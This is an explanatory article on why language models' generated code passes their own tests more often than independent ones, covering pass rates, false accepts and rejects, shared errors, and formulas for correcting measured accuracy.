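# Why code-generation models score higher on tests they write themselves than on independent tests

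## How tests score generated code, and how a model writes its own

Code generation means producing a computer program from a description in ordinary language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do this routinely. Researchers compare these models by giving each one the same set of programming problems, called a benchmark, and counting how many it solves. To check a program, they run it on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Each input and its correct output form a test case, and the test cases for one problem form a test suite.

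Language models now often write the tests for generated code, and sometimes the same model writes both. In that case, the code tends to score higher than it does on tests from another source. There are two likely reasons. The test inputs may miss the fault in the program, or the expected outputs may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault. Telling these apart requires a few definitions and an example small enough to check by hand.

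### From a problem statement to a pass rate

Scoring begins with a problem statement, such as "Given a list of up to 200,000 integers, each between 1 and 1,000,000,000, return the length of the longest strictly increasing contiguous run." "Contiguous" means the numbers are next to each other in the list, and "strictly increasing" means each is larger than the one before. For the list [1,3,5,4,7], the answer is 3, from the run 1, 3, 5. LeetCode, a popular practice site for programmers, has the same task with shorter lists and a wider range of values, titled *Longest Continuous Increasing Subsequence*.

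The model reads the problem statement and writes a program. A script then runs the program on every input in the test suite and compares each result with the expected output listed in the test case. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because nobody has vetted the code. A program passes the suite only if every result matches. The pass rate is the share of problems for which the model's program passes the suite in use.

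Researchers used to score generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution, a program accepted as correct, using overlap measures such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected that a problem has a huge number of correct programs, most of which look nothing like the reference. They also found that wrong programs from their model often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. They instead proposed HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

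The same paper popularised the usual way of reporting results, pass@*k*, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem passes. Chen and colleagues draw *n* programs per problem, count the *c* programs that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of } \left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The ratio of the two binomial coefficients is the chance that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* all fail. If 50 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 for that problem is 50/200, or 25%, while pass@10 is about 95%. The score therefore depends heavily on *k*. Codex, the model in the paper, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% when one success in 100 attempts was enough.

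With one attempt per problem, the pass rate is pass@1, the figure closest to what a user gets from asking once. Some evaluations make only one attempt. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), for instance, uses greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next piece of text, so each problem yields one fixed program.

### True accuracy, false accepts and false rejects

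People want to know the true accuracy, the share of problems for which the code is correct on every legal input. An input is legal if it is within the limits set by the problem statement. No test suite can measure this accuracy directly. In the run-length task, there are 10 to the power 1,800,000 lists of maximum length alone. A formal proof can cover all of them at once if somebody has written a precise specification and proved that the program meets it, but ordinary benchmarks test only a sample of inputs.

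A suite can therefore go wrong in two ways. One is a false accept, in which a wrong program passes the suite. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval. The problem asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, a Python collection that does not keep its order. The program still gave the right answers on the inputs in HumanEval's suite, so the benchmark counted it as correct until Liu and colleagues added more inputs.

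Tests can also falsely accept a program that is too slow. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a system for programming contests, uses the term "slow positives" for programs that give correct answers and pass the tests but would exceed the time or memory limit on more demanding ones. For example, a program for the run-length task might restart its count from every position in the list. Its answers would be right, but it would need about 20 billion comparisons on a fully increasing list of 200,000 numbers, and tests with ten numbers would not reveal this. The paper estimates that 62% of the programs its tests initially accepted were wrong. Generating extra tests and filtering the problems lowered this to 4%, though slow programs remained a problem on a significant number of tasks.

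False rejects, correct programs that fail the test suite, are common in benchmarks built from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the Python tool pylint in which the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. A model can fix the reported problem correctly, choose another name, and fail every test with an import error. OpenAI found tests that enforce unstated details of this kind in 35.5% of 138 audited tasks. The auditors had picked tasks that an earlier model did not reliably solve, so the share across the whole benchmark is presumably lower.

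The same benchmark can have both errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, are broken, and lists overly strict tests and low-coverage tests among the main causes. False accepts raise the pass rate above true accuracy and false rejects lower it, so the pass rate alone does not show how many of either a test suite produces.

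### The oracle problem

Scoring a program requires a way to tell correct behaviour from incorrect. Software engineers call the difficulty of doing this the oracle problem, and a test oracle is any procedure that does it, such as a manual check, a formal specification or a comparison with an earlier version of the program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues that draws on 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, points out that researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades, but none of the advances supplied the expected behaviour for those inputs. For example, a short script can quickly produce a million lists of integers, but finding the longest increasing run in each is a separate task. The survey compares real oracles with a hypothetical "ground truth" that always gives the right answer and is unavailable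 except in trivial cases. A sound oracle accepts only what the ground truth accepts, and a complete oracle accepts everything the ground truth accepts. When a test suite serves as the oracle, passing incorrect code (a false accept) is a failure of soundness, and failing correct code (a false reject) is a failure of completeness.

### Where the inputs and the expected outputs come from

Human authors can supply the correct outputs for a handful of tests per problem, but large suites are expensive to write and contest sites mostly keep theirs private, so a model is the obvious substitute. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of contest problems, had to make its own tests because neither LeetCode nor Codeforces, another large contest site, releases its hidden ones. According to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), AtCoder, a Japanese site whose official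 tests many researchers have used, stopped publishing them for new contests in December 2024.

Ma and colleagues define a test case as a pair (*I*, *O*) with *O* = *f*(*I*), where *f* is a correct solution to the problem. Methods of generating tests differ mainly in how they obtain the output *O*.

**Direct tests.** The model reads the problem statement and writes both the inputs and the expected outputs. Ma and colleagues call this "Direct Generation". *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which ran a model's programs against the same model's tests, calls it "Self-Direct". Here the model is the oracle, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that *O* = *f*(*I*), so a direct test is only a proposed test case and may be wrong. The method needs only the problem statement, so it also works for a new task that nobody has solved yet.

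In **reference-output tests**, the model supplies the inputs and a reference solution computes the outputs. Ma and colleagues call this "Input-Interpreter", and *Coding Triangle* calls its version, which uses random inputs, "Self-Random". The model often writes a generator, a small program that produces the inputs, because a few lines of code can create a list of 200,000 numbers that would be impractical to type out. The generator prompt in *Coding Triangle* asks for 50 inputs. Its worked example combines 10 fixed edge cases with 40 random lists, the largest of which can hold 100,000 values between 1 and 1,000,000,000. *VeriContest* also asks a model for generators, but takes the outputs from a formally verified program. It averages 246.4 such tests per problem.

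Liu and colleagues use a hybrid method in which ChatGPT writes a few seed inputs, a conventional program makes many small changes to them (such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list), and the reference solution supplies every answer. All of these methods require someone to have already solved the problem correctly, but Liu and colleagues found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

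**Tests written after the model has seen its own code.** The model again supplies both inputs and expected outputs, so these are direct tests too, but it can see the program as it writes them. *The Program Testing Ability of Large Language Models for Code* (Xiong, Guo and Chen, 2024) varied what the model sees next to the problem statement: its own program, a program by other models, a known correct program, or an empty placeholder where the code would go. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) added the setup most like everyday use of a coding assistant, where the model is asked for tests in the same conversation, just after it has written the code. The concern is that a model that can see the program can work out what the code returns and write that down as the expected output, whether or not it matches the problem statement.

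Independent tests, such as a contest's official suite, are made without the evaluated model, so the model has no influence on their inputs or expected answers. They can still be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues remark that AtCoder's official tests for some problems miss edge cases and can let wrong solutions through.

### One faulty program, three verdicts

Suppose a model writes the following Python program for the run-length task, with a list that holds at least one number.

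```python
def longest_run(a):
    best = current = 1
    for i in range(1, len(a)):
        if a[i-1] <= a[i]:      # should be <
            current += 1
        else:
            current = 1
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

The program goes through the list and counts the length of the current run. Its one error is using `<=` instead of `<`, which treats equal neighbours as increasing, so the program finds the longest run that never decreases. Programmers make this mistake too. Liu and colleagues use the exchange of "<" and "≤" as their example of a mutation rule, which adds small bugs to a correct program to check whether a test suite catches them.

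On the list [1,2,2,3], the program adds 1 to its count at every element, including the repeated 2, and returns 4. The right answer is 2, because the longest strictly increasing runs are [1,2] and [2,3]. Whether the program passes depends on the test.

| Test input | Who supplies the input | Who supplies the expected output | Expected output | Faulty program returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
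| [1,2,2,3] | the model | the model | 4 (wrong) | 4 | pass |
| large random lists, all values equally likely | the model's generator | a reference solution | the correct length | almost always the correct length | almost always pass |
| [2,2] | an independent author | an independent author | 1 | 2 | fail |

The direct test misses the fault because of a shared error. The model misread "strictly increasing" both when it wrote the code and when it wrote the expected output. The test therefore passes the wrong program, which is a false accept. It would also fail a correct program, which returns 2 on the same list, and that would be a false reject. The input itself is fine, since it contains the equal neighbours that the program mishandles.

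The random-list tests have correct expected outputs, but their inputs rarely expose the bug. Two neighbours drawn from a billion possible values are hardly ever equal, so the faulty comparison seldom affects the result, even in a list of 200,000 numbers. The program therefore passes nearly every test, even though the long lists and huge values make the suite look demanding.

The independent test is much smaller, but it catches the fault because its author thought of an edge condition, an input at or near a boundary, here the boundary between rising and level. LeetCode's version of the exercise includes a similar list among its worked examples, [2,2,2,2,2], for which the correct answer is 1 and the faulty program would return 5. A model given that statement would have a clear warning against the mistake, and anyone who ran the program on the worked examples would find the fault. Many real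 problem statements don't include such an example.

The program is wrong whichever suite is used, so it adds nothing to true accuracy. The two suites need different fixes. Recomputing the expected output for [1,2,2,3] with a reference solution would make that test catch the fault. The expected outputs for the random lists already come from a reference solution, so only different inputs would help.

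## How much higher models score on their own tests

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran many model-written programs for AtCoder contest problems on both the official tests and tests written by the same model. Models scored up to 40 percentage points higher on their own tests when they wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs. When a reference solution supplied the expected outputs instead, the largest gap was 5 points.

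### The AtCoder experiment

The problems come from the AtCoder Beginner Contest, a regular competition that grades its problems by letter. Level A needs only a few lines of code, while levels E and F usually depend on choosing the right algorithm. Zhang and colleagues describe their set as 200 problems, but they also list it as problems A to F of contests 175 to 374, which would be 1,200 problems. They probably mean 200 problems at each level, in which case the smaller result, an excess of 5 points, is ten problems. If the whole set held only 200 problems, each level would have about 33, and the smaller result would be weaker evidence because 5 points would be fewer than two problems.

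The researchers tested four models. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct are general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct specialises in programming, and QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Each model wrote one C++ program per problem, and the researchers compared the programs' results on three kinds of tests.

| Tests | Source of the inputs | Source of the expected outputs | Largest excess over the official pass rate |
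|---|---|---|---|
| Official | AtCoder | AtCoder | (baseline) |
| Direct ("Self-Direct") | the model | the model | 40 points |
| Random inputs ("Self-Random") | the model | a correct solution | 5 points |

Zhang and colleagues write "5%" and "40%", which are probably percentage points because the figures compare accuracies. Both figures are maximums, and the text gives no averages. The results for each model and level appear only in a chart.

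At level F, a model's own tests still marked its solutions as "Accepted" on some problems it could not solve at all. But pass rates on self-written tests stayed below 100%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such tests can still uncover some errors. This conclusion is safe for the random inputs, where every failure is a real fault, but less certain for the direct tests because some failures may be false rejects.

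The gap depends partly on how hard the problems are, because it can't exceed the share of programs that fail the official tests. A model that officially solves 95% of level A problems can gain at most 5 points there. A 40-point gap is possible only where the official pass rate is 60% or lower.

### What the 5 and the 40 can show

The random condition is easier to interpret because a correct solution computes every expected output, so a wrong program cannot pass by sharing an error with the tests. If the pass rate is still higher than the official one, the model's inputs must have missed faults that the official inputs exposed. The 5-point excess is a net figure, because any program that passed one of the incomplete official suites but failed on the model's inputs would reduce it.

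The two conditions used different inputs, so the experiment does not show that wrong expected outputs account for the 35-point difference between the maxima of 40 and 5. A model that has to work out the answers itself will probably choose much smaller cases than a generator produces, and these will miss different faults. The two maxima may also come from different models or different levels.

A cleaner experiment would keep the inputs of the direct tests, replace every expected output with the one from a reference solution, and run the same programs again. The change in the pass rate would be the effect of the model's wrong expected outputs, and any amount by which the pass rate still exceeded that on the official tests would be the effect of its inputs. Zhang and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

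They also don't explain what they did with invalid direct tests. Their description of Self-Direct mentions no filter. Elsewhere, they say they don't use direct tests to grade how well models write tests because most of the generated pairs are incorrect "and will be filtered out". But they didn't discard incorrect tests everywhere, because the experiment just before Self-Direct, in which models judge whether a test case is right, includes incorrect model-written cases.

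The description does not say whether the team removed the invalid tests, which affects what the 40 points mean. If the team removed them, every remaining expected output was correct, and the whole excess came from weak inputs or from suites with few tests left. If the team kept them, wrong outputs could have moved the pass rate either way, but in a long suite they should mostly lower it. If each test in a 50-test suite had an independent 10% chance of a wrong expected output, a correct program would pass the whole suite with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues put the share of incorrect cases at more than half. To score 40 points above the official rate on unfiltered suites of that length, a model's programs would have to repeatedly reproduce the wrong outputs in its tests. Filtering or very short suites seem more likely to explain the excess, but the description is too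 brief to settle it and does not give the number of direct tests per problem.

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the random inputs in Self-Random came from the paper's generator prompt, which asks for edge cases. If they did, the 5-point excess remained even after the model was asked for edge cases. If the inputs were purely random, asking for edge cases might have reduced the excess further, whereas adding more random inputs brings diminishing returns.

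### A second result from the same group

Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger collection of 1,840 problems from AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder, a Chinese practice site. They used three of the same models, with a later release of DeepSeek-V3, and asked for 50 direct tests per problem. When they checked the tests against a correct solution, only a small share were valid.

The collection also includes wrong programs that people had submitted to the contest sites, about 37 per problem. The direct tests often caught fewer than 60% of these, and they caught all of them for fewer than 10% of problems. But the models' own programs "easily pass" the models' own tests. On AtCoder problems with official tests, the programs did substantially better on the models' tests than on the official ones, though the text doesn't include a figure for the difference.

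This supports the first result but is not an independent replication, because Zhang and Ma are joint first authors of both papers and the models largely overlap. Neither comparison includes a run of one model's programs on another model's tests, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the tests being the model's own and how much from model-written tests being easy to pass, whoever wrote the code. Ma and colleagues favour the first explanation and attribute the high scores to the models' "cognitive biases". This is plausible because models tend to make similar mistakes, but a suite that misses 40% of human errors would be lenient towards almost any program.

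### Earlier studies

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues had eleven models write three tests for each of their own programs on two sets of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval+ (a version of HumanEval with many more tests). They also report a "pass rate", but it is the share of generated tests that a correct reference program passes, so it measures whether the tests are correct, not whether the model's code is.

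The best model, GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote correct tests 72.45% of the time on HumanEval+ when the prompt included its own program, while 61.7% of its programs were correct. The tests were still unreliable as a suite. If their errors were independent, a correct program would pass all three tests only about 38% of the time.

False rejects of this kind can cancel the gap or reverse it. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared the results of self-written tests with whether the programs were actually correct, for four models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HumanEval and MBPP, a program that failed the model's own tests was more often correct than wrong. These problems were easy for the models (GPT-4o solved 92.1% of HumanEval at the first attempt), so there were few wrong programs to accept by mistake, and faulty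 tests mainly rejected correct ones.

### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the AtCoder comparison. Its 40-point figure comes from four models from 2024 and early 2025, which are well behind current ones. Several 2026 studies are similar but measure something else. Konstantinou and colleagues, for example, counted the faults that generated tests detect and did not compare pass rates.

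The nearest substitute is a study of coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands in a software project until they consider a task finished. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a series of change requests in 140 open-source Python projects. After each request, the researchers ran hidden tests taken from the projects' histories and never showed the agents the results.

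The agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions, but passing these local tests barely predicted whether the code was correct. Submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests for the same request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. These figures imply that about 61% of submissions followed a passing run and that the rest failed about 9% of the time.

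For the submissions with a clean run, the local pass rate is 100% by definition and the hidden pass rate is 91.7%, a gap of 8.3 points. This gap is not directly comparable with the AtCoder figures because an agent can revise its code until its tests pass, and its local run can include tests that the project already had. Some of the hidden tests were also at fault. A model that re-examined the doubtful cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failed requests to the hidden test, usually because the test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it.

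Cuadron and Gupta ran a smaller experiment that was closer to the original design. Four models wrote test suites from the request alone. The researchers ran each suite on the developers' correct code. If the same model had produced a wrong solution to that request, they ran the suite on that solution too.

| Model | Suites that passed the correct human code | Suites that failed the model's own wrong code | Projects with wrong code to test |
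|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |

Fable 5's suites passed its own wrong code 87% of the time, more often than they passed the correct human code. A strong shared error would produce this pattern, but the result comes from seven projects, and the 95% interval for the 13.0% rejection rate runs from 1% to 29%. GLM-5.2's suites rejected most of its wrong code, but also most of the correct human code. With tests that strict, a model could easily score lower on its own tests than on independent ones. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't report how often the suites passed the model's own correct programs.

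*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that models had repaired after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite changed how existing code behaved. Nine wrong repairs by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, passed the tests that the model had written for itself. A single edge-condition input, which the researchers wrote from the release notes, exposed eight of the nine. The sample is small, however, and the result did not hold for a second model, qwen3.6.

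Agents also make the gap harder to define, because much of the test code they write has no expected output. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined the test files that agents created while fixing bugs in real projects. The files contained more statements that print a value than assertions, which check a value and fail if it is wrong. Printing a value can help an agent understand the program, but it cannot make a test fail. Writing test files was also not much of a sign of success, since Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.5% of the tasks it solved and 97.8% of those it did not. To repeat the AtCoder comparison with today's agents, researchers would have to ask for complete test cases, with an expected output for every input, instead of collecting whatever tests the agents write.

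## When an imperfect test suite overstates accuracy and when it understates it

A model's pass rate on its own tests can be far above its true accuracy, as in the AtCoder experiment, but it can also be too low if the tests reject enough correct programs. Whether it is too high or too low depends on how often the model's programs are correct, how often the tests reject a correct program, and how often they accept a wrong one.

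### The pass-rate formula

Let *a* be the model's true accuracy. Let *r* be the false-reject rate, the share of its correct programs that fail the suite, and *m* the false-accept rate, the share of its wrong programs that pass (*m* for "missed"). Correct programs that pass make up a share *a*(1 − *r*) of all programs, and wrong programs that pass make up a share (1 − *a*)*m*. The pass rate *P* is the sum:

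$$P = a(1-r) + (1-a)m$$

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems with *a* = 0.60, *r* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.50. It writes 600 correct programs, of which 570 pass and 30 fail, and 400 wrong programs, of which 200 pass. The pass rate is therefore 77%, which is 17 points above the true accuracy of 60%. Only 570 of the 770 passing programs, or 74%, are correct. Epidemiologists call this share the positive predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same formula for the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it.

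Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the size and direction of the error:

$$P - a = (1-a)m - ar$$

The pass rate is too high exactly when more wrong programs pass than correct programs fail, or (1 − *a*)*m* > *ar*. In the example, 200 wrong programs pass and 30 correct ones fail. Solving for *a* shows that the suite overstates any accuracy below *m*/(*m* + *r*) and understates any accuracy above it.

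With the rates in the example, the threshold is 91%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would score slightly too low on such a suite, at 92.75%, because it writes few wrong programs that the suite could miss and many correct ones that it could reject. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for the threshold when a language model grades other models' answers. A grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones overstates the accuracy of any model below 75% and understates the accuracy of any model above it.

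In the self-debugging study, the HumanEval programs that failed a model's own tests were more often correct than wrong, and high accuracy also helps to explain this. GPT-4o's programs were correct 92.1% of the time, so even a suite that caught every wrong program would fail more correct programs than wrong ones if it rejected 9% of the correct ones.

These rates have several names. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) calls *r* the "false rejection rate" and *m* the "false acceptance rate". *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) uses their complements, "fidelity" (1 − *r*) and "kill rate" (1 − *m*), and warns that a kill rate means nothing without the fidelity. A test that requires an absurd output rejects every wrong program, but also every correct one. For the same reason, *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review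 of the field, recommends running each suite on a pool of correct programs and a pool of faulty ones and reporting both results.

The formula is exact for any set of programs, provided *r* and *m* are the rates for those same programs. Rates measured on another model's code may not apply.

### How a weaker model can rank higher

Suppose a second model writes correct programs half the time, so *a* = 0.50. The false-reject rate is still 0.05, but the suite misses 80% of this model's wrong programs. Its pass rate is 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.875. The second model is 10 points less accurate than the first but scores 10.5 points higher. Only 54% of its passing programs are correct.

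This reversal needs different error rates for the two models. Writing the formula as

$$P = m + (1-r-m)a$$

shows that, for fixed *r* and *m*, the pass rate is a straight line in *a*. With the first model's rates, the slope is 0.45. A 10-point lead in accuracy would shrink to 4.5 points on the scoreboard, but it would still be a lead.

*m* probably varies between models, because it depends on the model's mistakes as much as on the tests. A program that crashes on every input fails almost any suite, whereas one that mishandles only adjacent equal elements in a list can pass thousands of tests. A model that makes mostly subtle mistakes will therefore have a higher *m* than one that makes crude mistakes, even on identical tests. If each model also writes its own tests, the suites differ too, so both error rates can differ between models.

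Rankings have changed in this way on a real benchmark, though developers wrote its original tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from Python projects. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches (code changes) that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The runner-up, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took first place.

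If the new scores equal true accuracy and the original tests rejected no correct patches, the formula gives an original *m* of about 44% for TRAE and 35% for live-SWE-agent. Both assumptions are questionable, because OpenAI found overly strict tests in this benchmark and the new tests may also reject some correct patches. But the agents' original scores were only 1.4 points apart, so a modest difference in *m* was enough to change their order.

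### Correcting the pass rate

If *r* and *m* are known, solving the formula for *a* recovers the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{P-m}{1-r-m}$$

In the first example, (0.77 − 0.50)/0.45 gives the correct value, 0.60. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

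The denominator, 1 − *r* − *m*, is Youden's *J*, a common measure of how well a test separates two groups. Here it equals the chance that a correct program passes (1 − *r*) minus the chance that a wrong one does (*m*). If the two chances are equal, the denominator is zero and the pass rate equals *m* whatever the accuracy, so no formula can recover *a* from the pass rate.

A denominator close to zero is nearly as bad. With *r* = 0.45 and *m* = 0.50, it is 0.05, and every accuracy from 0% to 100% produces a pass rate between 50% and 55%. A pass rate of 53% implies an accuracy of 60%, 54% implies 80%, and 56% implies an impossible 120%. Chance variation in the pass rate grows by the same factor. For known *r* and *m* and a benchmark of *n* problems, the standard error of the corrected accuracy is

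$$\frac{\sqrt{P(1-P)/n}}{|1-r-m|}$$

With 500 problems, the corrected 60% in the first example has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. If the denominator is 0.05 and the pass rate is 53%, the margin is about 87 points, so almost any true accuracy is plausible. Uncertainty about *r* and *m* adds further error, which a small denominator also magnifies.

If the denominator is negative, wrong programs pass more often than correct ones, and a higher pass rate means a lower accuracy. Edwards and colleagues point out that the algebra still works if both error rates are known. In practice the rates are estimates, and when the denominator is slightly below zero, a small error in either one can make it positive and reverse the direction of the correction. Rogan and Gladen didn't count such a procedure as a test, because they reserved the word for procedures that do better than chance.

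Applying one model's error rates to another model is also risky. Correcting the weaker model's 87.5% with the stronger model's *r* and *m* gives (0.875 − 0.50)/0.45, or 83%, although its true accuracy is 50%. The weaker model leads by 10.5 points in the raw scores and by 23 points after this correction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in real data. Two large models graded exam answers from two smaller ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one grader's *J* was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In one subject, a comparison that used the same grader error rates for both smaller models ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence.

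### Two ways for a wrong program to pass a test

The false-accept rate includes both failures from the run-length example. An **untriggered fault** occurs when the input doesn't expose the mistake, as with the random lists. A **shared error** occurs when the expected output repeats the mistake, as with the answer 4 for [1,2,2,3].

Yu and colleagues found an untriggered fault in 25 patches for Django, a Python web framework. The patches were supposed to pass a database password to another program, which requires a text string, but they left out the conversion to a string. All 25 passed the original tests, which tried only passwords that were already strings. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, describes getting the tests' expected results right as a central challenge, because generated tests can share the code's errors and agree with it.

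For a single test, let *t* be the trigger probability, the chance that the input makes the wrong program give a wrong answer. Let *s* be the chance that the expected output repeats that wrong answer when the fault is triggered, and *e* the chance that the expected output is wrong when it is not. The wrong program passes the test with probability

$$(1-t)(1-e) + ts$$

Suppose *t* = 0.20. If a reference solution computes the expected output, *s* and *e* are both zero, and the wrong program passes 80% of the time. If the model supplies the expected output, with *s* = 0.50 and *e* = 0.10, shared errors add 10 points and other mistakes in the expected outputs subtract 8, so the pass rate is almost the same, at 82%. The 8 points come from tests that the program fails even though its answer is right. A correct program would fail them too, so these failures don't reveal the fault.

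Wrong expected outputs can thus raise *m* through errors they share with the program or raise *r* through other mistakes, and the balance between these effects can reverse the direction of the bias. A program has to pass every test in the suite, and an incorrect one can pass some tests because their inputs don't expose its mistake and others because their expected outputs repeat it.

A suite of reference-output tests never rejects a correct program if the reference solution is correct and each input has only one right answer. In that case *r* = 0, and the formula simplifies to *P* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*m*. The suite can then overstate accuracy but never understate it, and it accepts a wrong program only when no test input triggers the program's fault.

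### Suites that reject most correct programs

Direct tests have no such guarantee, and recent experiments found that they reject correct programs at very high rates. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 2,464 programs for the HumanEval problems, of which 1,560 were correct according to the extended HumanEval+ tests. They asked several models to write a test suite for each problem from its description alone, then ran the programs through these suites.

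The suites caught nearly all the wrong programs, but they also rejected most of the correct ones. Suites written by Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the Qwen models in the experiment, caught 96.6% of the wrong programs and accepted 42.2% of the correct ones. In this pool, 63% of the programs are correct, but the formula gives a pass rate of only 28%. With these error rates, the suites would overstate accuracy only for a model that was right less than 6% of the time.

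Newer models did little better when they answered without reasoning first. GPT-5.1's suites accepted 36% of the correct programs and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 44%. On a subset of 80 problems, reasoning raised Opus 4.8's acceptance rate from 49% to 79% but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

The suites failed mainly because their expected outputs were wrong. Chen and colleagues kept the inputs from Qwen2.5-14B's suites and replaced each wrong expected output with a reference solution's output. The share of suites that accepted the reference solution rose from 21% to 69%. These suites still caught 94.6% of the wrong programs, so the inputs failed to trigger the faults in only about 5%. HumanEval's functions are short, however, and their faults are probably easier to trigger than those in contest programs or large projects.

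In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, four models wrote test suites for real software projects, eight per project, and the results were more mixed. The table restates those results as error rates, with 95% intervals in brackets. Its last column gives the pass rate for an imaginary batch in which 60% of the programs are correct human solutions and 40% are the model's own wrong ones.

| Author of the suites | *r* on correct human code | *m* on the model's own wrong code | Projects behind *m* | 1 − *r* − *m* | Pass rate of the 60% correct batch |
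|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% [36, 52] | 87% [71, 99] | 7 | −0.31 | 68% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% [58, 71] | 32% [7, 58] | 8 | 0.04 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 | 70% [63, 77] | 49% [22, 77] | 10 | −0.19 | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% [50, 65] | 17% [3, 33] | 20 | 0.26 | 32% |

The same batch would score 68% on Fable 5's suites and about half that on the others. The denominator of the correction is negative for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. For Kimi K3, it is so close to zero that a one-point error in the pass rate would change the corrected accuracy by about 25 points.

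The estimates of *m* are weak, though, because they come from so few projects. Fable 5's suites caught its wrong code 13% of the time, which is about the rate we would see if every suite for one of its seven projects caught the wrong code and every suite for the other six missed it. Judging by the intervals, the denominator is probably negative for Fable 5 and positive for GLM-5.2, but it could have either sign for Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6. The two error rates also come from different sets of projects, so part of the difference between them may be due to the projects.

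Between 11% and 24% of the suites, depending on the model, could not run at all. If Cuadron and Gupta counted these as failures of the human code, part of *r* reflects broken test files rather than mistaken expectations.

### The author's code and other people's code

A suite that rejects most correct human code may pass the code of the model that wrote it. A specification usually leaves some choices open, such as the wording of an error message or the order of items in a result, and the model may make these choices the same way in its program and its tests. Its program then meets requirements that aren't in the specification, while another programmer's equally correct program fails. For that programmer, *r* is high and the suite understates the accuracy of their code. For the model, *r* may be low, and if errors shared by its program and tests also raise *m*, the same suite overstates the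 model's accuracy.

When Yu and colleagues had a model write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and showed it the accepted fix, some of the tests required that fix's exact error messages or side effects. The researchers had to add a step that loosened these tests so that other valid fixes could pass.

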